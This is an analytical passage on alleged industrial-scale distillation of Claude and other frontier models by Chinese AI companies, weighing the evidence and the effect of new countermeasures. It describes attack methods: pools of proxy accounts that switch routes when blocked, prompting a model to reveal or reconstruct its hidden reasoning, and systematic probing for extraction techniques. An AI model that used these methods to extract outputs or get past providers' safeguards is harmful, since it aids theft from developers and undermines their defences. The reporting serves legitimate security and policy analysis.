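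According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The two periods overlap only partly, so the totals needn't conflict. The account numbers are harder to reconcile because the September report describes a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and doesn't give the size of the second.

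OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a letter dated February 12 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, as Just Security recounts. The letter also described training pipelines with several stages. Google's threat intelligence group documented similar attempts against Gemini.

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI followed in September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

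### Several access routes

The campaigns varied in how the attackers got access, which outputs they collected and how they used those outputs in training. The evidence on access is strongest, because providers can observe it directly.

The companies reportedly reached the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms that resell access, and proxy services that manage large pools of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. Each route an attacker adds therefore makes the campaign harder to stop.

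Some companies allegedly obtained Claude's replies through other people's requests. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from users of intermediary services, and that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude, but Anthropic found no sign that it gave those users Claude's answers.

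Customers' requests could also ease the shortage of good new prompts that limits many attackers. A company with millions of users receives a steady supply of prompts covering whatever those users want done. A surrogate trained on these prompts may therefore generalise better to real use than one trained on benchmark questions, though nobody has published a comparison.

### Several output channels

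Attackers collected Claude's ordinary answers, its reasoning, records of its tool use, and its judgements of other answers. They were most inventive in extracting the reasoning, which Anthropic's interface hides or summarises.

DeepSeek reportedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to an answer it had completed. Alibaba had Claude include its reasoning in the visible reply. Both approaches obtain reasoning through ordinary text output, so an attacker can try them even when the provider withholds the raw trace. The reasoning Claude writes on request may differ from its hidden reasoning, but that matters little for training a surrogate.

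Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered the hidden reasoning itself, by exploiting the way its API carries reasoning from one request to the next. Another company, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting reasoning. Most failed, and the company later used the ones that worked in a larger attack. This attacker was far more adaptive than those in most tests of distillation defences.

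Neither Anthropic's February post nor the distillation section of its September report mentions logits or log-probabilities. Anthropic's compatibility layer doesn't return log-probabilities, so an attack on Claude could not have used them. The two documents therefore provide no evidence that attacks based on probabilities work outside the laboratory, but they don't rule out the use of log-probabilities against other companies' models.

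### Several training stages

Developers reportedly used Claude's outputs at more than one stage of training. Anthropic says Alibaba turned the reasoning it collected into data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies. It says Xiaomi prepared data for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

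Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu allegedly created hacking exercises from public data on software vulnerabilities, collected solutions from the leading model of an American company other than Anthropic, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Zhipu also allegedly had Claude clean up previously extracted reasoning for training.

The evidence for these later stages is more indirect. A provider can recognise a request to grade an answer but usually can't see what the customer does with the grade. But some of the accused companies also used Claude as a programming assistant, which could have shown Anthropic how they trained their models. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to help build environments for reinforcement learning.

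The documents support the claim that real campaigns combine access routes, outputs and training stages. They don't compare a combined campaign with a simpler one, so the evidence that a second training stage helps still comes from laboratory experiments.

### How firm the attributions are

Anthropic attributed the campaigns itself, using IP addresses, payment details, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations from other companies. It says this evidence led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If so, people at those companies almost certainly used Claude.

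The reported volumes are less certain than the identities of the companies involved, because proxy services mix traffic from many customers. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided the traffic among the three companies.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic published volumes, descriptions and some sample prompts for the distillation campaigns, whereas for a network of fraudulent dating apps in the same September report it published domain names and an IP address that other investigators could look up. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and in its February post it cited the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. These interests don't justify dismissing the allegations, but they make access to the underlying data more important.

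The agencies' advisory adds official support, but its details should be read with care. It lists GPT-5 among the models from which DeepSeek took data "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The advisory itself dates R1's release to early 2025. DeepSeek later updated both models, which could explain GPT-5's inclusion, but in that case the stated period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers.

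The advisory and Anthropic's account also differ on Moonshot. NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot names only Opus models. Elsewhere, Anthropic says one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos class, but it describes only Zhipu as having targeted Fable, and says Zhipu gave up.

### Whether the copying worked

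The advisory concludes from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. This inference is weak because the number of exchanges shows only how much a company could have learned from Claude, and its model may have gained most of its ability from other sources.

Many of the exchanges may not have produced training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges, about three million over ten days, to clean text it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some requests partly to serve their customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the results. A programming agent can also make dozens of calls to complete one task, so 100,000 exchanges may cover only a few thousand tasks.

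Even so, a shortage of data is unlikely to have limited these companies. Zhang and colleagues improved some surrogates with about 10,000 reconstructed reasoning traces, less than 0.01% of the number of exchanges attributed to Alibaba.

Measuring what the data added would require training the same model with and without it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of this kind, which compared copies of one pretrained student trained on the content users normally see, with and without the teacher's exact reasoning. Only the accused companies could run the equivalent test on Qwen or Kimi.

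Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The second finding would mean that a surrogate learns reasoning it can apply far outside the attacker's prompts. That would contrast with the 2023 experiments, in which broad imitation of ChatGPT left LLaMA no better at exams or programming. But the September report gives no data for either finding, so readers cannot tell how large the transfer was or which base models it involved.

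GLM-5.3 is the most suggestive individual case. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic cited a US government assessment that it was the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date. The model came out after Zhipu's alleged campaign to extract hacking skills, and its ability is what one would expect if the campaign had worked. But Zhipu also wrote its own exercises and trained the model in other ways, and the assessment doesn't separate the effects of that work from those of the alleged campaign.

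The best public evidence of the training itself comes from Chinese developers' own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used GPT-4o mini to translate them, producing 10,750 examples for training Qwen2.5-72B. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. These papers are good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models in several steps, but they describe small, openly reported projects, so they don't confirm the covert campaigns.

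### What the accused said

In its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek stated that the pretraining data for V3-Base, the model underlying R1, came from web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained such text, so V3-Base may have learned from it indirectly. This account covers only the pretraining of V3-Base and predates the 2026 accusations, so it doesn't address them.

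The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report stated that the figure covered only the final training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was not a full account of the model's cost even without distillation.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's accusation in October. Alibaba did not respond to questions about its researchers' papers in November.

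The Chinese government's position is known mainly through a US official. According to The Straits Times, American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not tell companies to distil American models. Two Chinese government bodies did not respond to Reuters.

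A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What the new countermeasures achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports "early evidence" that new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. News outlets were less cautious that month, reporting that Anthropic had cut distillation by up to 99%.

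This figure appears to refer to reasoning tokens. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the number distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". That is a fall of 90% to 99%, so the two statements match. The range is wide, since attackers would still get ten times as much reasoning after a 90% fall as after a 99% fall.

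Anthropic restricted how reasoning data can move between accounts, added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and imposed bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests on persistent abusers. It reports that the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate is per request, the classifier would block fewer than 1,000 in every million legitimate requests. Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

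The fall is probably real, but it's narrower than the headlines suggest. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the count would also fall if attackers switched to a technique its classifier missed. The count covers reasoning tokens but not final answers, code or grades, all of which can train a surrogate. Even a 99% cut may leave a lot of extraction, since the same cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left about 1.5 million.

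Attackers can also switch to other models. When Anthropic's safeguards hampered Zhipu's attempts to extract hacking skills from Fable, Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Extraction from one model can therefore fall more than extraction across the industry.

OpenAI measured its defences with an internal test rather than customer traffic. Automated attackers that adapted their methods tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because the attackers adapted, this test is harder than those most academic defences have faced, but OpenAI ran it itself and changed the model and the safeguards together. A low average success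 rate can also include a method that works reliably. Anthropic saw one company make 12,000 attempts. With a 0.2% chance of success for each, about 24 of that many attempts would succeed, and the attacker could then try those methods again at scale.
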